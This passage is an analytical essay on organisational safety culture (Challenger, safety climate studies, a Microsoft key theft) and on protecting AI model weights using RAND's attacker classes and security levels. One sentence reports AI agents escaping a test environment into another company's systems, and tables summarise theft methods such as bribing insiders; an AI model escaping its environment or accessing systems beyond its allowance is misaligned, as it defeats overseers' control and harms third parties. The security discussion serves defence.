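Kroll and colleagues dismiss the Swiss cheese model as an older one that assumes failures are random. This is a fair objection to multiplying the layers' failure rates together, though Reason himself argued that culture matters because it is widespread enough to weaken every layer. *Organizational Risks* gives an extreme example of people making a layer useless. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros, though the Air Force has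 denied this.

### How NASA came to launch Challenger

Reason's model does not explain why people who can see a hole do not close it. Vaughan, a sociologist, tried to explain this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of reading NASA's records. Her explanation was the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually accepts a departure from its safety rules because nothing bad has resulted yet.

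Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against the burning gas inside. The design called for hot gas never to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one. They studied the damage, calculated how much more the ring could have lost before it leaked, and noted that a second ring lay behind it. They judged the risk acceptable on that basis. Later damage within the calculated margin seemed to confirm the calculation, and when the damage got worse, they revised the margin.

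In January 1985, during a launch in unusually cold weather, soot blew past the first ring in two joints. That April, gas burned through the first ring in another joint and damaged the second. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, which the responsible manager waived before every flight. The engineers did all this openly, in the proper meetings and with the proper paperwork. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure.

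On the evening of 27 January 1986, with frost forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. They did not want to fly with booster joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers pointed out that the rings sealing the joints had also been damaged in warm weather. In earlier reviews the contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but this time the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they could not prove that the cold would cause a failure. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

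Better evidence was available that evening. The engineers' charts included only flights with damaged rings, and among these, temperature seemed to make little difference. The flights left off the charts had all had fairly warm joints. All four earlier flights with joints below 65°F (18°C) had suffered damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer flights.

The shuttle programme's record of safe landings was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. A vehicle that is lost once in every 25 flights on average has a probability of 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent, of completing its first 24 flights safely. NASA's record was therefore compatible with a 1-in-25 risk of losing the shuttle on each flight, which nobody there would have knowingly accepted. AI developers rely on the same kind of weak evidence when they cite years of releases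 without a catastrophe.

Vaughan's account also suggests that an open culture alone may not prevent an accident. The Thiokol engineers could speak freely and did so for hours, but the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissent also needs protected channels and real power to affect the decision.

### Evidence from surveys and injury records

A single disaster cannot show how much safety culture changes the risk of an accident. To measure the effect, researchers usually study "safety climate", employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. It is the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can measure, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. For a long time, the questionnaires were of doubtful value. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, a study of one such questionnaire, reports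 that most researchers had never checked theirs against accident rates or any other measure of safety.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of groups as different as oil workers, soldiers, nurses and hairdressers. Safety climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour among individuals and 0.51 among groups. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its square gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about a quarter.) Of all the factors examined, group safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Workers' knowledge of safety correlated strongly with their behaviour, at 0.61, but its correlation with accidents was only −0.11 and could have been due to chance, so training records are weak evidence that a company is safe.

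Most of these studies surveyed people only once, and they often asked the same person about both the safety climate and their own behaviour. Someone who likes their employer may answer both questions favourably, which would inflate the correlation. Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) combined a much larger set of data, 203 samples with 186,440 people, and also examined job demands. Burnt-out employees worked less safely and engaged ones more safely. In every industry studied, a supportive environment explained more of the differences in safety than any other resource employees had. These results, too, are mostly correlations.

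He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, describe safety climate as "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", based on several meta-analyses, including those of Christian and Nahrgang. "Predictor" is a doubtful word for studies that asked about climate after the injuries had happened. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, realised that these studies might have measured the effect of injuries on climate, since people who have seen a colleague get hurt may think less of their employer's safety. They therefore separated the studies by whether climate or injuries were measured first. In their results, a negative correlation means that a better climate went with fewer injuries.

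| What the studies compared | Samples | Total sample size | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier injuries and the organisation's climate | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
| The organisation's climate and later injuries | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
| Earlier injuries and employees' view of management's commitment to safety | 6 | 120 | −0.22 |
| Employees' view of management's commitment and later injuries | 10 | 431 | −0.30 |
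| Earlier injuries and an individual's own view of the climate | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 |

Injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries. With such small samples the difference could easily be due to chance, and Beus and colleagues call it very small. Climate and injuries seem to influence each other. Climate accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in later injuries, and less when the researchers followed the injuries for longer. The results also varied so much between workplaces that climate may have had no effect in some. Management's commitment to safety, as employees saw it, predicted later injuries more consistently.

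The true effect could be larger than these figures. American auditors have estimated that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries, partly for fear of discipline. If employees report a smaller share of injuries where the safety climate is bad, the worst workplaces will look safer than they are.

Injuries affect how safe staff think their workplace is, which makes surveys of safety climate hard to interpret at AI developers. Staff at a company that has never had a serious accident will tend to think it safe, and may say so in a survey, whether the company has been careful or lucky.

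### From frequent injuries to rare catastrophes

Even a strong result about workplace injuries would leave the risk of catastrophe uncertain, because the studies with large samples cover injuries such as falls and cuts, while the evidence on disasters comes from individual cases. Griffin and Curcuruto, who study safety climate, report that reviews of major accidents consistently find causes in management, while the meta-analyses concern the safety of individuals.

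Companies have confused personal safety with process safety before. BP's refinery at Texas City had a respectable record on personal injuries when an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. An independent panel found that BP had treated its low injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Handrails and hard hats prevent common injuries, but an explosion can come from a faulty level gauge that has never hurt anyone. Surveys on accidents may also leave out the engineers who maintain the gauge. Researchers have since tried to measure the safety climate around industrial processes separately. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) did so with a large sample of chemical workers and the incidents at their plants.

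The people at risk also differ. A miner who ignores a rule endangers himself and his friends, so he has a reason to be careful regardless of his employer, whereas an engineer who copies model weights to the wrong place endangers strangers and will probably never learn what happened as a result. Beus and colleagues found a weaker relationship between safety climate and later injuries when they counted only serious injuries (−0.08 against −0.24), but the lower figure comes from only two small studies and is too uncertain to rely on.

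Waiting for more data will not settle whether safety culture affects the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that a developer with a poor culture has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and that a good culture halves it. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of data in each group to detect the difference. With a dozen developers, that would take nearly 800 years. Evidence will therefore have to come from near misses and close study of individual failures.

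### The stolen Microsoft key

The best-documented case connecting a weak security culture to theft by a state is a breach of Microsoft. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers used to certify that a user had logged in, which let them forge these certificates.

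The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government had set up to investigate serious intrusions, published its review in April 2024. It judged that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It mostly cited ordinary omissions. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. But by then staff had stopped replacing such keys because doing so by hand had caused an outage, and nobody had built an automatic process or an alert for old keys. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open government ones.

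The State Department discovered the intrusion using an alert its own analysts had written and detailed logs it paid extra for. Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft in September 2023. It later realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

Microsoft's suspension of key replacement closely resembles Vaughan's pattern. Replacing keys caused trouble, so staff suspended it, and as long as nothing happened nobody had a pressing reason to resume it. The board also compared Microsoft with other large cloud providers and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. Few accident inquiries make such a comparison, and it strengthens the case that Microsoft's habits were at fault, and not just the difficulty of resisting a capable state. But neither Microsoft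 nor the board established how the hackers obtained the key. Failures of culture explain why a seven-year-old key still worked and why Microsoft did not notice its use, but they may not explain the theft.

Microsoft had started a security programme in November 2023 and expanded it after the review. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, gave its product divisions their own deputy security chiefs, and made security part of every employee's performance review. It also moved its signing keys into protected hardware and automated their replacement. Outsiders can understand and check the replacement of keys much more easily than they can confirm a change in priorities. In July 2025 attackers, including Chinese groups, broke into many organisations through a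 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that the company's first repair had not fully closed. The affected versions of SharePoint ran on customers' own machines, so the attacks provide little evidence about the reforms to Microsoft's cloud.

Model weights are like the signing key stolen from Microsoft in that a thief who has the file needs nothing else. Losing weights is worse, though, because Microsoft could cancel the stolen key and issue a new one, while a developer has no way to cancel stolen weights.

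### Four mechanisms at AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build frontier models. They draw on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms that they believe now operate together at AI developers.

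Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Boeing chose to modify an old aircraft because Airbus had announced a competing one and a new design would have taken too long. AI developers also compete, and their governments describe AI as a matter of national survival. Barkett and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. The pressure is plausible, but their evidence for the shift is thin. They cite a mathematical model of an AI race, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, and papers on the rhetoric of racing and on cooperation between developers. None of these is a study of how a developer decided to release a particular model.

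False assurance from success is the mistake of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, staff at an AI developer trust both the model and the tests, and they are less suspicious of the next, more capable model. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing made a version of this mistake when it told regulators that the 737 MAX's new flight-control software had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's software differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. An AI developer would make the same argument if it relied on the good record of an earlier, less capable model. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into another company's systems, as a sign that the danger is real.

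Vaughan calls the third mechanism structural secrecy. In a large organisation, each department knows only part of the story and reports upwards in summary, so information can be lost without anyone hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to dealing with small faults informally, so nobody who could have seen the pattern learned of them. Barkett and colleagues suggest that safety researchers at AI developers may find a problem but have no say in the release. They cite several researchers who resigned and complained publicly that products came first. These accounts are first-hand, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

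Finally, oversight loses its independence. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled agency engineers who objected. AI developers similarly write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues consider this perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms. Their word for it, "erosion", does not fit AI developers very well. The aviation authority had decades of experience and the legal power to ground an aircraft, and it gave up some of its independence. Most AI developers have never had a regulator of that kind, so they lacked independent oversight from the start.

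The choice of cases limits what the comparison can prove. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Measuring that would require a comparison group of organisations that worked under similar pressure and had no disaster. The research on aircraft carriers has the opposite problem, since La Porte and Roberts mostly chose organisations with good records.

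As evidence that the mechanisms are general, Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from railways to hospitals. But the more common the mechanisms are, the weaker a sign of danger they are at any one company. If nine in ten large companies showed all four, and every company that later had a disaster did too, finding them at a company whose risk was estimated at 1 per cent would raise that estimate only to 1.1 per cent.

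They also acknowledge that when a developer revises its safety policy, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it is learning from experience or slowly lowering its standards. They propose checking whether the revision followed new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's move, which would suggest drift. Researchers could do this now with published policies. The timing may often be ambiguous, because a competitor's new model is both a commercial threat and a source of new information about risks, but this would still be a better test than another analogy with NASA.

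The analogy is also weak in a way that might favour the developers, since many of their employees have read about Challenger and whole teams work on ways AI could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the organisation's structure stays the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### Culture as an explanation

Critics of this approach object that investigators only discover a bad culture after an accident. Once a shuttle has exploded, every waived constraint looks like a symptom of bad culture, but the same waiver in a programme without accidents would pass for sensible engineering. An explanation that only works after a disaster would be of little use to anyone running a company. Barkett and colleagues concede the central point, that the full evidence for normalised deviance exists only after the failure.

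The loss of a second shuttle partly answers the objection. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, contrary to its design, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. The investigators concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. Vaughan had not predicted the accident, but her 1996 book had described the same pattern at NASA. The prospective studies that Beus and colleagues collected also measured safety climate before the harm occurred, but they studied injuries rather than catastrophic accidents.

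The Columbia accident gives less reason for optimism about remedies. NASA had received a detailed diagnosis after Challenger and reorganised its safety work, but it still repeated the error. Kroll and colleagues offer a reason why such reforms disappoint. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and it affects which actions people regard as legitimate. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating it like an operating system that engineers can install. A company can buy training courses and appoint a safety officer without changing its culture.

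Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department, a risk model and a programme of internal stress tests. One test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose. In experiments, telling one member of a group to play devil's advocate also had little effect, because the others knew that the disagreement was part of the procedure.

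Even if nobody can install a culture, Kroll and colleagues suggest that a developer can do more than hope for a good one. Their most useful example comes from the technology industry. Large internet companies have specialists in "site reliability engineering", who keep services running. These specialists agree with management in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. Once the service has used up its budget, new features have to wait. Executives can usually overrule this, but they have to do so openly and explain their decision afterwards.

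The engineers need less courage than those at Thiokol did, because they can rely on a decision that management made before there was a product to release. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works partly because customers leave a service that keeps failing, which gives the company its own reason to honour the agreement. A developer that guards its weights badly loses no customers as long as nobody steals them. Kroll and colleagues expect that where safety conflicts with a company's interests in this way, the commitment will have to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

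## Deciding what to protect and against whom

A developer needs to guard a model's weights only if it plans to keep them closed, so it has to decide whether to publish them before it chooses any defences. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter in support of open weights. The case for them is largely practical. A business that downloads a model can run it on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes down. Researchers can examine the model itself, whereas users of a closed model see only what the developer's filters let through. The letter is good evidence that businesses want open models, but not that any particular model is safe to publish.

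The case against open weights is that anyone can train away a published model's refusals, and that a developer can't withdraw weights once they are published, so it has reason to wait when nobody is sure what a model can do. This argument has little force for a model that would hardly help an attacker, and the two sides may disagree about fewer models than they seem to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has rejected a ban on open models while calling for tests of them. RAND left the choice to an assessment of each model's risks, and suggested that developers might protect a potentially dangerous model by default until somebody has assessed it.

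Developers also have intermediate options. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes giving the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, or releasing a model in stages so that problems can appear before more people have it. It warns that the research needed at each stage can take weeks, months or sometimes years. Meta tried the first option with LLaMA, which leaked within a week, so a developer that shares weights with hundreds of outsiders should probably assume that they will become public.

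### How long a stolen copy stays valuable

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A thief's advantage should therefore be short, because anyone can download a model as good as the stolen one about four months after its release. If a developer releases a new best model every six months, and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any time before the next release, the copy will stay ahead of the open models for an average of only 1.3 months. A developer might reasonably ask whether preventing this justifies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on security.

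The calculation counts from release, but the weights exist earlier. A thief who copies them three months before release has a seven-month lead. If he keeps his access to the developer's network, he can copy each new model and never fall behind.

Even four months can matter a great deal. If Claude Mythos Preview had been stolen on its first day, for example, the organisations with early access would have lost the time they needed to repair their software. The lag may also be longer for a model that its developer withholds, since competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use. In a particular dangerous skill, the lag may be much longer than the average.

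The risk of sabotage is another reason to protect a model that rivals can match. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working on defences against the most capable states, argued that a country running level with a competitor has more reason to sabotage it. An intruder who can reach the weights may be able to alter them or the training data, perhaps so subtly that the developer only notices slower progress. This risk is no lower when a competitor has released an open model.

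### Nine kinds of attack and five classes of attacker

A developer that has chosen to keep a model closed has to decide which attackers to prepare for. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the usual starting point. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that his team began with the weights because they combine so many costly inputs. The weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, whereas many engineers need to know the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

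RAND interviewed 32 people, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. More than half had worked at frontier AI companies, including fourteen current senior employees and four independent experts who had previously worked at one. The rest were six national security officials, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 methods that attackers might use to get at weights, drawing on these interviews and published sources, and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, interception of data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. RAND looked for a real case of each method and found one for the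 great majority. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several reported cases that were not public.

RAND then divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the resources behind them.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
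| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

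The classes describe operations, so the same state may mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. According to RAND, the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a frontier developer would be unwise to assume it is not a target. The budgets leave out what a state has already spent on tools and infrastructure, which it can reuse at little extra cost.

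Insiders fit awkwardly into this scheme. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill, but already has the access that a gang would spend months trying to get. RAND grouped insiders with gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

### What the feasibility scores mean

The experts also estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds another 20. These are some of the scores RAND published:

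| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

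The scores assume an average technology company with only basic protection, and "success" means completing a step towards the weights, not stealing them. A score of 5 for deceiving staff therefore does not mean that a gang has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a model from a well-defended developer. Developers also cannot multiply the scores for several steps to estimate the chance of theft, because each score already allows for the attacker's ability to carry out the earlier steps.

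These scores are rounded estimates based on expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures, and RAND used what it called a "center of mass" of their views. It overruled experts only where a known case contradicted them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about physical intrusion, spying and what states can do, so the scores are least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. RAND thought the scores were more likely to be too low than too high, because several of the national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

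RAND treats a method with a score of 1 as probably infeasible for that class of attacker, which is optimistic. If a method works one time in ten, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65 per cent of the time. Attempts against the same company are not fully independent, because a defence that stops one will often stop the next, but a developer that expects many attacks should not ignore methods that score 1.

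Some scores have probably also gone out of date. RAND marked those it expected to change quickly, but it did not mark the row for unknown software flaws. By May 2025, according to Thiergart, somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the Linux kernel, and newer models are considerably better at this. An individual with a few thousand dollars may now be able to do some of what required a gang in 2024.

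### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which that level's attackers had more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with the attack method it blocks. It then adjusted the lists of defences in discussion with experts. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

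SL1 consists mostly of standard commercial products, sensibly configured. At SL2 a company applies good industry practice everywhere and keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL2 does not protect against insiders, which RAND called one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level. SL3 does, mainly by limiting how many people can access the weights and what they can do with them. At SL4 developers must build some critical protections into the hardware, which may mean changing how they set up data centres. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

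RAND's confidence also varies with the level. It defines SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop most or all of the relevant attacks, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. They were divided on the top levels, with some thinking that the SL3 measures would stop anyone and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether only a few dozen people should have access to the weights.

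There is much stronger evidence that the attacks exist than that a given list of defences will stop a given class of attacker. RAND did not test the lists against real attackers, and it presents them as a rough guide, not a standard. The experts also agreed more about what belonged on each list than about which items matter most, which makes it harder for a developer that cannot implement everything at once to decide what to do first.

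### Choosing a level for a model with serious cyber skills

Suppose a developer expects its next model to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software better than any open model. Criminal gangs could make money with a copy, and intelligence agencies could use one for espionage, so the developer should expect OC3 and OC4 operations. SL2 is not designed to stop either. If the model is better than a leading state's own tools, it may also attract an OC5 operation, but the developer cannot have SL5 ready in time. It therefore has to choose between SL3 and SL4.

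Suppose also that a theft would do $10 billion of harm, including $2 billion to the developer through lost business and lawsuits. The chances and costs in this table are also invented.

| Level | Chance of theft | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's share | Extra cost of reaching the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 30% | $3 billion | $600 million | Already paid |
| SL3 | 15% | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $100 million |
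| SL4 | 5% | $500 million | $100 million | $600 million |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 is worthwhile for everyone, including the developer, which spends $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $300 million. Going on to SL4 costs $600 million and prevents another $1 billion of expected harm, but it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $200 million. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore stop at SL3, even if it has estimated every risk correctly. RAND made a similar point, that letting companies set their own security goals is reasonable when only their own money is at stake.

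A developer that chooses too low a level risks a loss it can never reverse. Too much security also does damage, though it is harder to see. Research slows down, some staff leave, and safety researchers have more trouble studying the model. Organisations that would have used the model to repair their own systems may get it late or not at all. A less careful competitor may also overtake the developer, and the extra security would then be protecting only the second-best model. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration, so the $600 million in the example is at least as uncertain as the chances of theft.

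The developer also has to decide before it knows what the model can do, because the weights are worth stealing before training ends and some SL4 measures take years to put in place. A developer that waits for test results will have to protect the finished model with whatever defences it already has. RAND advises completing one level before paying for the next, but starting early on anything with a long lead time.

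### Guarding what researchers know

A developer's methods may be worth as much to a competitor as its weights. In July 2026 RAND extended its scheme to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model is useful immediately but goes out of date, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. However, the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a method, so methods are valuable to fewer thieves.

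Methods are harder to guard because a training method may exist in code, in a document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these. Important ideas can also be stated very briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea as valuable as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

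The extended scheme lists 44 methods of attack in the same nine categories. In 25 of them, the attacker relies on people, physical access or intercepting data, compared with 15 of the 38 methods for weights. The twenty experts who contributed thought even amateurs could carry out some attacks, because these depend on the victim's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or careless handling of departing staff. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds thought costly physical protections were essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted they were worthwhile.

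The five levels for insights build on the levels for weights, and a developer can choose one level for its insights and another for its weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At first this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it, and at the third level it becomes a formal system. At the fifth level, researchers on the most secret projects could not work remotely or move between projects, and might have to live on site.

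Compartments also recreate, by design, what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. A researcher who cannot see a neighbouring project cannot notice that it is dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers from the second level upwards, but these would help only people who were able to see the problem.

### What developers have promised, and the levels they have reached

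Most leading developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these policies and found commitments on weight security in all but that of the South Korean company Naver. The commitments differ greatly in how verifiable they are.

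Google DeepMind's framework follows RAND's levels most closely. It recommends security level 2 (SL2) for models that cross its first thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully replace a team of AI researchers. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt SL4 together. The SL2 recommendation looks low, because RAND did not design that level to stop criminal gangs or insiders, and both would have obvious uses for a model with dangerous cyber skills.

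Microsoft promises to protect its high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which corresponds roughly to SL3. For its most dangerous category, Meta promises to prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which is a much easier promise to keep. The Emirati company G42 has its own numbered levels, which do not match RAND's because level 2 already refers to state-sponsored attackers.

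OpenAI listed practices such as access management and auditing for models with "High" capability, but didn't name the attackers these should stop. In the version of its framework that METR quoted, OpenAI said it had no models at the next level, "Critical", and expected to update the framework before reaching that level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

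Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually specific. For models that required its "ASL-3" standard, the company aimed to be highly protected against most attempts to steal their weights by criminal gangs, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. This is close to SL3. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Inadequate security may therefore no longer oblige Anthropic to stop development when a competitor is close behind.

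Developers first made these commitments voluntarily, but a California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In a separate study of nuclear, chemical and health care security, RAND found that successful regimes also need somebody to verify compliance and a way to enforce it.

Developers do not publish the security levels they have reached. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some others were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the industry, and it is about a year and a half old. She also mentioned that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. If so, their employers had not met one of the basic requirements of SL2.

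### Whether SL5 is possible without government help

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart also thinks SL5 will require developers, cloud companies and the government to work together, though she thinks developers could reach SL4 without such coordination. Her group, the SL5 Task Force, has about 40 members from across the industry and aims to give American developers the option of SL5 by 2028.

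A rich company might be able to build most of the SL5 protections alone. RAND left out of its SL5 list any measure that would require novel research or might prove impossible. Much of what remains is therefore engineering, and developers already spend enormous sums on data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction and critical components that are mathematically proved correct. This partly answers Thiergart's question of whether a developer could run a model for users at SL5. But the facilities would have limited connections and fixed software, which would suit some government work better than a popular chatbot, and the design does not cover training.

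Companies would find it much harder to replace the government in vetting staff and testing defences. They cannot investigate a job applicant as an intelligence agency can, and they do not know what the most capable states can do. Even a developer that built everything on RAND's list could not find out whether its defences would stop an OC5 operation unless people with similar abilities tried to break in.

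Government methods might not suit the developers, however. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the industry, which relies heavily on foreign researchers, and thinks dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She wants to adapt what the government already does and invent the rest, with incentives such as cheaper electricity for companies that reach a certain level of security. Government involvement does not guarantee success either, since RAND's examples of well-funded organisations that suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies.

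## Keeping the weights from being copied out

Many of the protections RAND lists are ordinary engineering, but the order matters. Limiting the data that leaves one cluster of machines achieves little if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a server with no such limit, so a security team starts by finding out how many copies exist.

### Finding the copies and putting them in a few places

A model in commercial use exists in many copies. Training software regularly saves the weights, in files called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Keeping one a day for three months leaves about 90 files, and the last few are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Engineers then make smaller versions that run faster, researchers train variants for experiments, and every data centre that serves customers needs its own copy. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed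 its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the places where customers could use its main models. Versions for national security work ran on two more Amazon clouds.

The team lists the copies by searching the company's storage for files of the right size or format, then compares the results with a register that lists an owner, a purpose and a deletion date for each copy. The register doesn't prevent theft, but it lets the team delete copies no one needs. This matters because, by RAND's scores, state attackers are very likely to find a less secure copy. Researchers spend some time on paperwork and occasionally lose an old checkpoint they would have liked to revisit. If a later search finds a copy missing from the register, the team has to delete it and find out how it got there. If searches never find an unregistered copy, they may not be covering the right machines.

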